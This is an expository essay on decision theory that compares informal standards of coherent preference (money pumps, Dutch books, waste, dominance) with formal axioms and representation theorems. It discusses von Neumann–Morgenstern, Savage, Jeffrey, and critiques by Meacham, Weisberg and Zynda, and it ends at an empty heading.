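# Informal and formal standards of coherent preference

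## What are preferences, and what would make them coherent?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Normative decision theory sets a deliberately low standard for the preferences and beliefs of a rational agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as a minimal account of rationality, which considers only whether an agent's wants and beliefs fit together, not whether the wants are appropriate or the beliefs reasonable. For example, a man who would rather count blades of grass than hear an opera breaks no rule of decision theory.

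Philosophers and economists judge the coherence of preferences by two standards. By the informal standard, an agent is incoherent if its preferences lead it to act in ways that leave it worse off by its own standards, for example by paying for something it could have kept for free. By the formal standard, an agent is incoherent if its preferences break any of a short list of axioms, the conditions under which one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. Many authors hold that an agent who fails the formal standard will, in some situation, also fail the informal one.

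### Preferences

A preference is a comparison. To prefer tea to coffee is to find tea more desirable, or more worth choosing, than coffee, and one can do that while disliking both. Theorists start from a single relation, "at least as preferred as", and define everything else in terms of it:

- An agent strictly prefers X to Y when X is at least as preferred as Y but the reverse does not hold.
- An agent is indifferent between X and Y when each is at least as preferred as the other.
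- An agent has a preferential gap between X and Y when neither is at least as preferred as the other.

Gaps are the least familiar of these. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a book-length defence of expected utility theory, gives the example of someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. The fruits have such different qualities that the person neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. A small improvement to either fruit would make an indifferent person prefer it, but someone with a gap may still be unable to compare the two.

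Whether gaps can exist depends on what one takes a preference to be. Economists often treat preferences as nothing more than dispositions to choose, an approach called revealed preference theory. A person at the fruit bowl has to do something, so on this view every pair of options gets a ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On their view, someone can reach for the apple without having judged it better than the orange, or just as good.

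### Lotteries, credences and expected utility

Choices rarely have guaranteed results, so the theory needs options that involve chance. A final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a three-in-four chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of a holiday in Amsterdam. Some authors call a lottery a "prospect". A guaranteed outcome also counts as a lottery, one that gives that outcome a probability of 1.

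The probabilities on a roulette wheel are known, but even good weather statistics do not determine the chance of a storm on a particular day. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit therefore has to rely on how confident she is that a storm will come. A credence is such a degree of confidence, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Most people's credence that a tossed coin will land heads is one half.

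A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not measure pleasure or money, and one person's numbers have no common scale with another's. They summarise a ranking, and if the agent's preferences over lotteries are regular enough, they also show how large the steps in the ranking are. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

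EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, describes a traveller with an appointment. Walking gets her there a little late whatever happens, which has a utility of −1. The bus gets her there early if the traffic is light (utility 1) and very late if it is heavy (utility −2). If she thinks heavy and light traffic equally likely, the expected utility of the bus is (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5. This is higher than −1, so she should take the bus. If her credence in heavy traffic is above two thirds, she should walk instead. At 0.8, for instance, the expected utility of the bus is −1.4.

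Expected utility theory generalises the bus stop example. According to the theory, for any rational agent there is some utility function such that lottery X is at least as preferred as lottery Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least as great as that of Y. When decision theorists say that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, they mean that its preferences are the same as if it had calculated expected utilities and followed the result, whether or not it does any arithmetic.

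### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used four axioms to identify the preferences that one can represent in this way. Let X, Y and Z be any lotteries, and let pX + (1 − p)Z be the compound lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. (A diner looking at two dishes prefers one of them or likes them equally.)
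- *Transitivity.* If X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y stands in the same relation to Z, then so does X. (Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.)
- *Independence.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any p above 0 and below 1 it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z. (Someone who prefers tea to coffee would rather toss a coin for tea or water than toss it for coffee or water.)
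- *Continuity.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly better than Y in its eyes and some other mixture of them is strictly worse. (A pedestrian crosses a quiet street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, at a minute risk of death, but would not cross a motorway for it.)

Textbooks word independence and continuity slightly differently. The versions above use strict preference throughout, and Gustafsson defends a strict-preference version of independence.

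Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. A result of this type is called a representation theorem. Because the theorem holds in both directions, violating even one axiom rules out such a representation, and for two of the axioms it is easy to see why. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no assignment of numbers can represent a preferential gap. Numbers also can't represent cyclic preferences, because if A's number is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, then C's can't be larger than A's.

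### Two standards

Cyclic preferences also give the best-known illustration of the informal standard. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, a job candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more, so he slips the dean $20 to switch. He prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it carries more prestige for only a little less money, so he pays another $20 to switch again. But he prefers A to B for the same sort of reason, and he pays a third $20 to return to A. He now has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

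A series of offers like the dean's is a money pump. It leads an agent, by its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. The candidate did badly by his own standards, because he would rather have contract A than the contract A less $60 that he ended up with. Decision theorists call this a dominated choice, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

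The formal standard applies to the ranking itself, whether or not the agent ever trades anything. Comparing the candidate's preferences (C over A, B over C, A over B) with the axioms is enough to show that they violate transitivity. He is incoherent by both standards, but it is not obvious that the same is true of the person with a gap between the apple and the orange. The gap itself violates completeness, so that person is incoherent by the formal standard. Yet if they just take the apple and eat it, no one would say they had lost anything.

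The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about expected utility theory, which seems to require both that an agent's preferences be consistent and that the agent prefer the means to its ends. Representation theorems make these seem like a single requirement, but there are many ways to be consistent, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

### Theorems and arguments

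Much of the writing that connects the two standards mixes mathematics with philosophy, and readers can easily assume that the philosophy is as certain as the mathematics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences which satisfy their four axioms have an expected utility representation. Showing that a rational agent's preferences satisfy those axioms requires a separate argument, with premises about rationality that the proof does not supply.

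Dutch books show how much the extra premises can matter. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it does not. She pays $1.20 for the pair and gets back one dollar whether or not it rains. Her prices violate the laws of probability, which require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1. According to the Dutch book theorem, whenever betting prices violate these laws, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book.

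The Dutch book theorem is about prices, so more premises are needed to reach the usual conclusion about beliefs, that credences which violate the probability calculus are irrational. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) counts three premises, of which only the theorem is mathematical. Another, which links belief to betting, is that an agent with credence p in a proposition will buy a bet on it for anything less than p times the stake. The remaining premise is that credences are irrational if, through that link, they lead the agent to a dominated series of choices. The philosopher Alan Hájek counts four premises, and every objection he discusses in *Dutch Book Arguments* is to one of the three besides the theorem.

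Some versions assume much more. In *Rationality (Lecture 6)*, Pacuit lists as a premise that a practically rational agent rates an act as best exactly when it maximises her expected utility. An argument with that premise might still show something about credences, but it could not also give a reason to maximise expected utility, since it assumes that rational agents do.

Money-pump arguments also need philosophical premises, and Gustafsson lists his. One is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. Another is that if certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even for people whom no one ever tries to exploit. A critic can therefore agree that the candidate would lose his $60 but deny that this possible loss makes his preferences irrational.

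### Origins

These ideas are older than the debate about how they connect. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli stated something close to the principle of maximising expected utility. According to Bradley, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the first axiomatic derivation of it in "Truth and Probability" (1926), though without a full proof. Ramsey also warns there of "a book being made against you", and Hájek treats this as the start of the Dutch book argument. In a 1937 paper, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the betting approach, using bets that are called off if some condition fails. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's major contribution, according to the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, was to try to ground expected utility in preferences over lotteries. They published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, but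 writers often give the date as 1947 because the first edition lacks the appendix with the axiomatic treatment, as the bibliography of *Axiomatic treatments of utility from von Neumann & Morgenstern onward* notes. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that probabilities come attached to the options and derived both credences and utilities from preferences alone. A year later, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early version of the money-pump argument, aimed at preferences that violate transitivity.

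## Which choices count as self-defeating?

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to expected utility for readers interested in artificial intelligence, gives a simpler example than the job candidate's trades with the dean. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before the pineapple arrives, someone offers her a free swap to onion and then another back to mushroom, and she accepts both. Like the candidate, she ends up where she started, in her case a penny poorer.

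The penny can stand for the time she spent moving slices around. She also doesn't have to pay at every step. In a version of the case in *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, only one of the three preferences has to be strong enough to be worth a penny. A diner who never paid for anything would avoid the loss, but *Money-Pump Arguments* rules this out with a further premise about rationality. Anyone who strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, so some payment, perhaps a tiny one, would still leave X the better option.

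Yudkowsky treats the pizza case as one of a large family of results that share a form. If you are "not shooting yourself in the foot in sense X", then others can view you as having "coherence property Y". In the pizza case, X is paying for a series of swaps that ends where it began, and Y is a consistent ranking of the toppings. In another of his cases, Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. He could save more people by moving the money. Here X is leaving people to die whom the same budget could have saved, and Y is a consistent price per life. A consistent price per life is a different property from a consistent ranking, and neither amounts to maximising expected utility.

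Arbital describes a coherence theorem as a result showing that an agent must be "consistent in way X, or else penalty Y happens". But its examples include results that involve no penalty, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem connects failing to maximise expected utility with dominated choices. Whether breaking an axiom brings a penalty therefore depends on which penalty is meant.

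### Four kinds of self-defeat

At least four different penalties appear in these arguments:

- *Waste.* The agent ends up with less of some good than it could have had, and with more of no other good.
- *Dominance by states.* A state of the world settles everything the agent is uncertain about except its own choice. The agent's choice has a worse result than some available alternative in at least one state, and a better result in none.
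- *Sure loss.* In every state, the agent has less money than if it had turned down every offer.
- *Exploitation.* The agent knows what offers are coming and still pays for something it could have kept for free.

Exploitation entails the other three, at least when the payment is in money. Someone who knowingly pays a penny for a slice of pizza already on her plate ends up with a souring of what she had, meaning a version that is certainly worse in one respect she cares about and otherwise the same. This is waste, because she has less money and no more pizza. It is also a sure loss, because she is a penny poorer in every state, and her choice is dominated by states for the same reason.

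The reverse implications need extra conditions. A sure loss implies dominance by states if the agent could have turned down every offer and prefers more money to less. A sure loss counts as exploitation only if the agent also knew which offers were coming. Dominance by states does not imply a sure loss. Suppose a shop gives away two kinds of raffle ticket, one that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $10 on heads and $5 on tails. Taking the first kind is a dominated choice, but the agent loses no money because the ticket is free.

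When outcomes are certain and the agent wants more of every good on the list, a wasteful choice is also dominated by states, since there is only one state to consider. But even under certainty, a choice can be dominated by states without being wasteful. A person who prefers oranges and picks an apple gets a worse result in the only state, but she has not wasted anything in the sense defined above, because she has an apple that she would not have had if she had picked an orange.

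Dominance by states also depends on how one divides the states. A student might reason that she will either pass the exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would rather not have spent the evening revising. The reasoning is bad because revising affects whether she passes. The comparison is fair only if the agent's choice does not influence which state is actual.

Definitions of this kind of dominance differ slightly, and the difference matters for agents with preferential gaps. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, calls a strategy dominated if some other strategy never does worse and does strictly better in at least one situation. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between an apple and an orange. One gamble yields an apple on heads and $5 on tails, and another yields an orange on heads and $6 on tails. The orange is not worse than the apple, so the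 second gamble dominates the first by Shah's definition. The corresponding principle in *Money-Pump Arguments* requires the dominating gamble to have an outcome at least as preferred in every event. The agent does not find the orange at least as preferred as the apple, so the second gamble does not dominate the first by that definition. For an agent without gaps, the two definitions are equivalent.

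### Passing up a gain

An agent can also do badly by refusing a trade. Yudkowsky describes someone whose credences in three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, add up to 0.9. She can give up one apple in return for 1.1 apples if the first outcome happens, 1.1 if the second does, and 1.1 if the third does. She would get 1.1 apples whatever happened, but she values the offer at only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples, so she turns it down. Nobody has taken anything from her, but she ends up with less than she could have had, whichever outcome happens.

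*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* draws the same distinction with an agent that won't trade a mushroom for a pepper, or a pepper for two mushrooms. Making both trades would leave it one mushroom better off. But nobody can pump resources out of an agent that keeps refusing to trade, so being safe from pumping doesn't prove that an agent has a utility function. One of the speakers points out that this inference also requires assuming that the agent won't pass up certain gains.

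Gustafsson thinks that passing up a gain is not a sign of incoherent preferences. Suppose a stranger offers an agent a dollar, then another, and so on forever. The agent can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, it would have been a dollar richer if it had stopped one offer later, and never stopping is worst of all. Every option is therefore wasteful, even though the agent's only preference is for more money over less. If waste were enough to prove preferences irrational, that preference would be irrational. Exploitation is different because the agent can always avoid it by walking away with what it had.

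The job candidate with the three contracts shows how narrow this standard is. Suppose a different series of offers leaves him with the assistant professorship less $20, when he could have had it for free. He has wasted $20. But he started with the full professorship, so he hasn't paid for something he could have kept, and since he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, he may well think he is better off than when he started. Gustafsson does not count this as exploitation.

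The endless offers show that waste isn't always proof of irrational preferences. But waste could still count as proof when there are finitely many courses of action, since at least one of them is then always free of waste. By that rule, the person who refused to trade one apple for 1.1 is irrational, and it is hard to see how she has done well by her own standards. If only exploitation counts as self-defeating, agents with sensible preferences can always avoid it, but her refusal doesn't count.

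### What the agent wants

All four kinds of self-defeat depend on facts about what the agent wants, and waste depends on them most obviously. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges | Total if an apple is worth −2 and an orange −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 | −23 |
| After giving 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | −21 |
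| After giving 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| After giving 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | −17 |

She ends with three fewer apples and the same number of oranges, so she would have done better not to trade. She treats an orange as worth at least 4 apples when she gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, but as worth at most 2 apples when she gives an orange for 2 apples. These valuations are inconsistent if apples have any positive value to her.

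A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay suggests one with negative values. Perhaps Alice doesn't want the fruit and is trying to end up with as little bad stuff as possible. If an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, her total goes up with every trade, as the last column shows. With apples at −2, all three trades are improvements for any orange value between −8 and −6.

Yudkowsky had allowed for this. He says that Alice does worse "if apples have any positive value to her at all", so the comment does not catch him in a mistake. It does show how much work the proviso does. Someone who watched the trades and knew nothing about Alice could not tell whether she was a hopeless trader or a competent one with a shed full of rotting fruit. (It would also matter whether she could throw the fruit away for free. If she could, every one of her trades would look foolish again, because she had a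 better alternative all along.)

Whether Robert's choice is self-defeating also depends on his values. Suppose he moves $100,000 from treatment that would save eight old people to treatment that would save two children. Six fewer people survive, which is a waste of lives if he counts every life equally. But if he thinks a child's life is worth five times an old person's, he has saved the equivalent of ten old people instead of eight.

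Knowing that an agent likes apples is also not enough to judge whether its choice is self-defeating. Another comment on the essay describes someone who takes two clean apples instead of three wormy ones. If the list of things he values has a single entry for apples, he counts as having wasted one. Listing clean and wormy apples separately fixes this, but someone then has to decide how fine the distinctions may become. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept (2019)* points out that a traveller who pays to go in a circle may value the round trip.

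Even the example of the diner's penny rests on an assumption of this sort. Her rankings of the toppings are circular, so they cannot show that she ended up worse off than she began. Her separate preference for a mushroom slice and a penny over the same slice without the penny does show this. She has therefore done badly by her own standards, but only one of her preferences supplies that standard, and it is used to fault the other three.

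### What the agent knows

Suppose a woman sells her bicycle for $100 on Monday because she drives to work. The buyer knows that the council will close her road on Tuesday, but she doesn't. On Tuesday she buys the bicycle back for $120. She has the bicycle she started with and $20 less, just as the diner has her mushroom slice and a penny less, yet there is nothing wrong with her preferences. The buyer made $20 because he knew about the closure. On Monday it made sense for her to prefer $100 to a bicycle she didn't need. Selling it would have left her better off if the road had stayed open, so her choice was not even dominated by states.

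Gustafsson requires that the agent in a money pump know the whole decision problem in advance, including every offer that will follow each acceptance or refusal. The exploiter must not rely on any knowledge about what will happen that the agent lacks. This condition rules out cases where the agent loses to someone better informed, since that need not be a sign of irrationality. A loss is harder to excuse when the agent was told everything beforehand.

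The agent must know which choices it will face and what each of them leads to, but the condition does not require it to know how every coin will land. If a choice is dominated state by state, not knowing the state is no defence, because the alternative would have been at least as good in every state.

The pizza case does not meet this condition as Yudkowsky tells it. The diner pays a penny for a slice of pineapple without knowing that she will be offered onion. She could reasonably say that she paid for the pineapple because she expected to eat it. Telling her about all three offers beforehand would take away that excuse, but it would also let her foresee the result of the trades and refuse one of them. So the case as it stands does not show that cyclic preferences can hurt someone who looks ahead.

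Someone who turns down a bet at a price she thought fair a minute ago may only be learning from the offer, since the person making it may know more than she does. Her refusal therefore does not show that her preferences or credences are incoherent. Yudkowsky observes that when an intelligent stranger wants to buy a bet from you, his interest is evidence that you have priced it too low, and if he wants to sell, you may have priced it too high. So in real life it is a bad idea to offer to buy and sell the same bet at one price.

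### Which preference should go?

Suppose the diner does know all the offers, goes round the circle anyway, and agrees that she has behaved foolishly. She now knows that something has to change, but not what. Three toppings make three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of strict preferences. Two are cycles, her own and its reverse. The other six are consistent orderings, any of which would save her the penny. She can reach a consistent ordering by reversing any one of her three preferences. If she can also be indifferent between toppings, she has thirteen consistent rankings to choose from.

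She could also resolve the conflict by no longer caring about pennies, time or anything else she might spend on swapping slices. Few people would recommend this, but the informal standard allows it. She behaved foolishly because she held four preferences at once (the three in the cycle and the one for keeping her penny), and giving up any one of them would end the conflict.

Similarly, avoiding waste does not determine how Robert should weigh children against the old, and it may not even determine a single price per life once he has decided. Suppose he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects everything that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between. Yudkowsky notes that these choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well.

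## What do representation theorems prove?

Robert's choices didn't determine an exact price per life because he had no options at the prices in between. With options at every price, he would have had to commit to a single figure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern get exact utilities in much the same way. Their agent has preferences over lotteries at every probability from 0 to 1, so another comparison can always narrow the range.

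### Building a utility function

Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can assign the best outcome, Cardiff, a utility of 1 and the worst, Amsterdam, a utility of 0. Bangkok's utility is then the probability at which she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that yields Cardiff with that probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If she prefers the lottery at a 90% chance of Cardiff, prefers Bangkok at 50%, and is indifferent at 70%, Bangkok's utility is 0.7.

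The axioms guarantee exactly one such point. Independence makes a higher chance of Cardiff always better than a lower one, so she switches only once as the chance rises. Continuity means that if she prefers the lottery to Bangkok at some chance, she still prefers it at a very slightly lower one, so there is no lowest chance at which she prefers the lottery. Likewise, there is no highest chance at which she prefers Bangkok. At the switching point, then, she prefers neither, and completeness implies that she is indifferent. Someone who violated completeness might prefer the lottery above 80% and Bangkok below 60% but be unable to rank them in between, and no single number would describe her preferences.

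The number for Bangkok also predicts choices that the traveller has not yet made. Would she rather toss a coin for Bangkok or Amsterdam, or have a 40% chance of Cardiff and otherwise go to Amsterdam? The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the other lottery has 0.4, so she should prefer the 40% chance. The axioms give the same answer without any utilities (in each lottery below, she goes to Amsterdam if she doesn't win Cardiff):

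1. She prefers an 80% chance of Cardiff to a 70% chance, by independence. The two lotteries differ only in a tenth of the probability, which goes to Cardiff in one and to Amsterdam in the other.
2. She is indifferent between the 70% chance and Bangkok, so by transitivity she also prefers the 80% chance to Bangkok.
3. By independence again, she would rather toss a coin for the 80% chance or Amsterdam than for Bangkok or Amsterdam.
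4. A coin toss for an 80% chance of Cardiff is a 40% chance of Cardiff, so she prefers the 40% chance to the coin toss for Bangkok.

The last step treats a lottery over lotteries as the same thing as a single lottery with the same overall chances. This assumption isn't among the four axioms, but von Neumann and Morgenstern build it into their framework. The general proof applies the same procedure to every lottery, replacing each outcome with the chance of Cardiff that the traveller finds equally good and then working out the overall chance of Cardiff. That overall chance is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers lotteries in which it is higher.

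The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam got 20 and Cardiff 100 instead, Bangkok would get 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant never changes how expected utility ranks the lotteries, and no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve that ranking. Squaring the original utilities, for example, keeps the three cities in order (1, 0.49 and 0), but a 60% chance of Cardiff would then score 0.6 and rank above Bangkok, although the traveller prefers Bangkok.

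It is therefore meaningless to say that Cardiff is twice as good as some other city, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. But the sizes of the steps between cities can be compared. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is 7/3 times as large as the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales (0.7 against 0.3, or 56 against 24), because this ratio is determined by how she ranks lotteries.

### Savage's probabilities

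Unlike the traveller's lotteries, Savage's options do not have given probabilities. They are acts, where an act is any function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. To find the agent's credences, Savage assumes that people would rather stake a prize on whatever they think more likely. If a mountaineer would rather win $100 if there is a storm than if there is fog, she is more confident of a storm. Her preferences between such bets therefore rank events by how likely she thinks they are.

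To turn this order into numbers, Savage divides the world into small, equally likely pieces. Suppose the mountaineer doesn't care which of a hundred raffle tickets carries her prize. Each ticket then has a probability of 1/100. If she is indifferent between winning $100 if there is a storm and winning $100 if any of thirty particular tickets is drawn, her credence in a storm is 0.3. In place of a raffle, Savage uses an axiom which ensures that the agent can always divide the states into events as small as the comparison needs. This requires infinitely many states, though *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft by the philosopher Edward Elliott, cites later theorems that require only finitely many.

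Savage proved that if preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function can be combined with a utility function so that expected utility ranks the acts as the preferences do. The utility function is unique in the same sense as the traveller's. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* points out that in theorems like Savage's, the probabilities are unique relative to the order of confidence that the preferences induce.

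The method works only if the prize is worth the same whatever happens. If the prize were a pair of dry socks instead of $100, the mountaineer might prefer to win them in a storm, when she would need them, even if she thought a storm less likely than fog. Savage's axioms either exclude preferences like this or require the outcomes to be described in more detail.

### Jeffrey's propositions

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave up Savage's division into acts, states and outcomes. All three become propositions, which one can think of as sets of possible worlds, and the agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true. As Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, sets out a simple version of the theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average value of the worlds in which it is true. Each world counts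 in proportion to its probability given the proposition:

Des(A) = P(w₁ | A)V(w₁) + P(w₂ | A)V(w₂) + …

This theory lets probabilities depend on what the agent does, so it avoids the mistake of the student who argued that revising was pointless because she would pass or fail anyway. Suppose she values passing at 10 and an evening of revision at −1. If she has a 90% chance of passing with revision and a 50% chance without, the desirability of revising is (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × −1) = 8. The desirability of not revising is 5, so she should revise. Savage's framework gives this answer only if one first redescribes the states so that they don't depend on her choice.

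The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem, but in this setting preferences usually don't determine a unique set of probabilities. Someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely, and values them at 1 and −1, ranks heads first, "heads or tails" second, and tails last. So does someone with a credence of 3/4 in heads who values heads at 2/3 and tails at −2. A richer set of propositions rules out some of these alternatives, but it rules out all of them only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. The two frameworks therefore differ in how much a ranking reveals, even setting aside the question of what credences are.

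### Axioms that only make the proof work

The axioms of these theorems differ greatly in how much they resemble demands of rationality. Transitivity looks like one, and to many people so does independence (later sections discuss the arguments about both). Other axioms, called structural axioms, are included because the proof needs them.

The clearest example is the set of acts that Savage's theory requires. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) describes a choice between walking and paying to take the bus. There are two states, light and heavy traffic, and three outcomes: early with a ticket, late with a ticket, and a little late without one. With three possible outcomes in each of two states, there are nine acts in Savage's sense, of which the traveller can perform two. Another would get her there early in heavy traffic and late in light traffic, and Savage requires her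 to rank it too. It would be odd to call her irrational because she had never formed a view about that act. Bradley thinks that rationality surely does not require opinions about everything.

A defender can weaken the requirement so that a rational agent doesn't need all these preferences, only ones that could be extended to the full set of acts without violating an axiom. Bradley develops an account of this sort for people with limited time and imprecise opinions. But if an agent's preferences can be extended in several ways, the agent has several expected utility representations, and the theorems no longer provide the exact numbers they were supposed to.

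Continuity is harder to classify. It seems reasonable for the ten-dollar bill across the street, but in some settings it limits how valuable anything can be. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes n tosses. The expected utility is (½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no finite sum. Easwaran (2014) says in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that the usual axioms exclude such games by implying that utilities have an upper limit, but give no reason for any particular limit. The axioms therefore rule out an agent who finds each prize twice as good as the last, but that agent has not obviously reasoned badly.

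The theorems start from premises about a preference ranking and conclude that certain numbers describe it. None of them is about losing money or paying for what one already has. The closest to an exception is an axiom of Savage's that Elliott counts as a dominance condition. Roughly, replacing a worse outcome with a better one should make an act better, or at least no worse. But Savage assumes that agents respect this condition. He does not show that an agent who violates some other axiom will violate it too.

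### Holmes and Moriarty

These theorems show only that an agent that satisfies every axiom can be represented as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare this with a bank machine, which can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who begins as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences as they were. Holmes is now highly confident that a certain course of action would put Irene Adler in peril, and he very much wants her to be in peril. Yet he still prefers, and takes, the course that keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so applying a representation theorem to them yields the credences and utilities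 he had before the blow, not the ones he has now. One can still represent him as maximising expected utility, but he no longer maximises it relative to his actual credences and utilities.

The theorem does not show that nobody could be in this condition. Perhaps nobody could be, because preferences cannot diverge so far from beliefs and desires, but that is a substantial claim about minds and needs a separate defense.

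The same gap appears in arguments about how people ought to choose. If rational preferences satisfy the axioms, it follows that rational agents can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that they must actually maximise it. Meacham and Weisberg imagine Jones, who pours a fine whisky down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. As long as his preferences match those of some possible maximiser, perhaps a puritan, he meets all the argument's requirements so far.

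Closing the gap requires the assumption that if a unique pair of probability and utility functions represents an agent's preferences, then these are the agent's real credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg call this assumption Representation Accuracy, following the philosopher David Christensen. They think it fails whether one takes it as a factual claim or as a definition.

As a factual claim about people in general, expected utility theory conflicts with a lot of evidence. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, though they would save $10 either way. Psychologists have also found regular violations of both independence and transitivity. One can always make the theory fit by adding a fondness for grocery bargains to the shopper's utilities, but then "utility" covers every habit and impulse that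 affects her choices, and she could never fail to maximise it.

Representation Accuracy applies only to agents who satisfy the axioms, so this evidence does not refute it, but no evidence supports it either. There are many ways someone could come to have such preferences, and psychologists have no experience of agents who have them. This is the weaker half of the case against the assumption, because idealised models often describe things that no one has encountered. Meacham and Weisberg answer that an idealisation is justified only if it fits the real cases better than rival theories do, and they think expected utility theory predicts human choices less well than its rivals do.

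If the assumption is treated as a definition, it needs no evidence, because "credence" and "utility" then refer to whatever numbers the theorem delivers. But this makes the demand to maximise expected utility pointless. Anyone who has credences and utilities in this sense already maximises, and the demand does not apply to anyone who violates an axiom, because they have neither. The definition would also imply that Holmes still had his old beliefs, even if he now sincerely expected Irene Adler to come to harm.

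### Credences that are not probabilities

Another problem is that Savage's theorem singles out a unique probability function only if we assume that the agent combines credences with utilities by multiplying and adding. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) showed that without this assumption the same preferences also fit credences that break the laws of probability.

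Elliott discusses an example of Zynda's in which each probability p becomes 9p + 1, so impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. These numbers do not add up as probabilities do. If traffic is certain to be either heavy or light, and the two are equally likely, each gets 5.5, which makes 11, but "heavy or light traffic" gets 10. The preferences stay the same if the rule for combining credences and utilities also changes, so that each event contributes its new credence times the utility, minus the utility.

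Here is what happens to the choice between walking and the bus, with the utilities from the original example:

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic | Total | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | (5.5 × −2) + 2 = −9 | (5.5 × 1) − 1 = 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Walk | (5.5 × −1) + 1 = −4.5 | (5.5 × −1) + 1 = −4.5 | −9 | −1 |

For every act, the total is nine times the expected utility, so an agent who used Zynda's numbers and rule would always make the same choices as an expected utility maximiser. The agent's preferences therefore can't be the reason to say that its credences are probabilities.

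Zynda concludes that defenders of probabilistic credences have three options. They can deny that attributions of credence describe anything real. They can treat credences as purely qualitative, so that there is a fact about whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not about how much more likely. Or they can appeal to other considerations, such as simplicity, to single out the probabilistic representation as the true one, which the theorems alone cannot do.

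### A link that ought to hold

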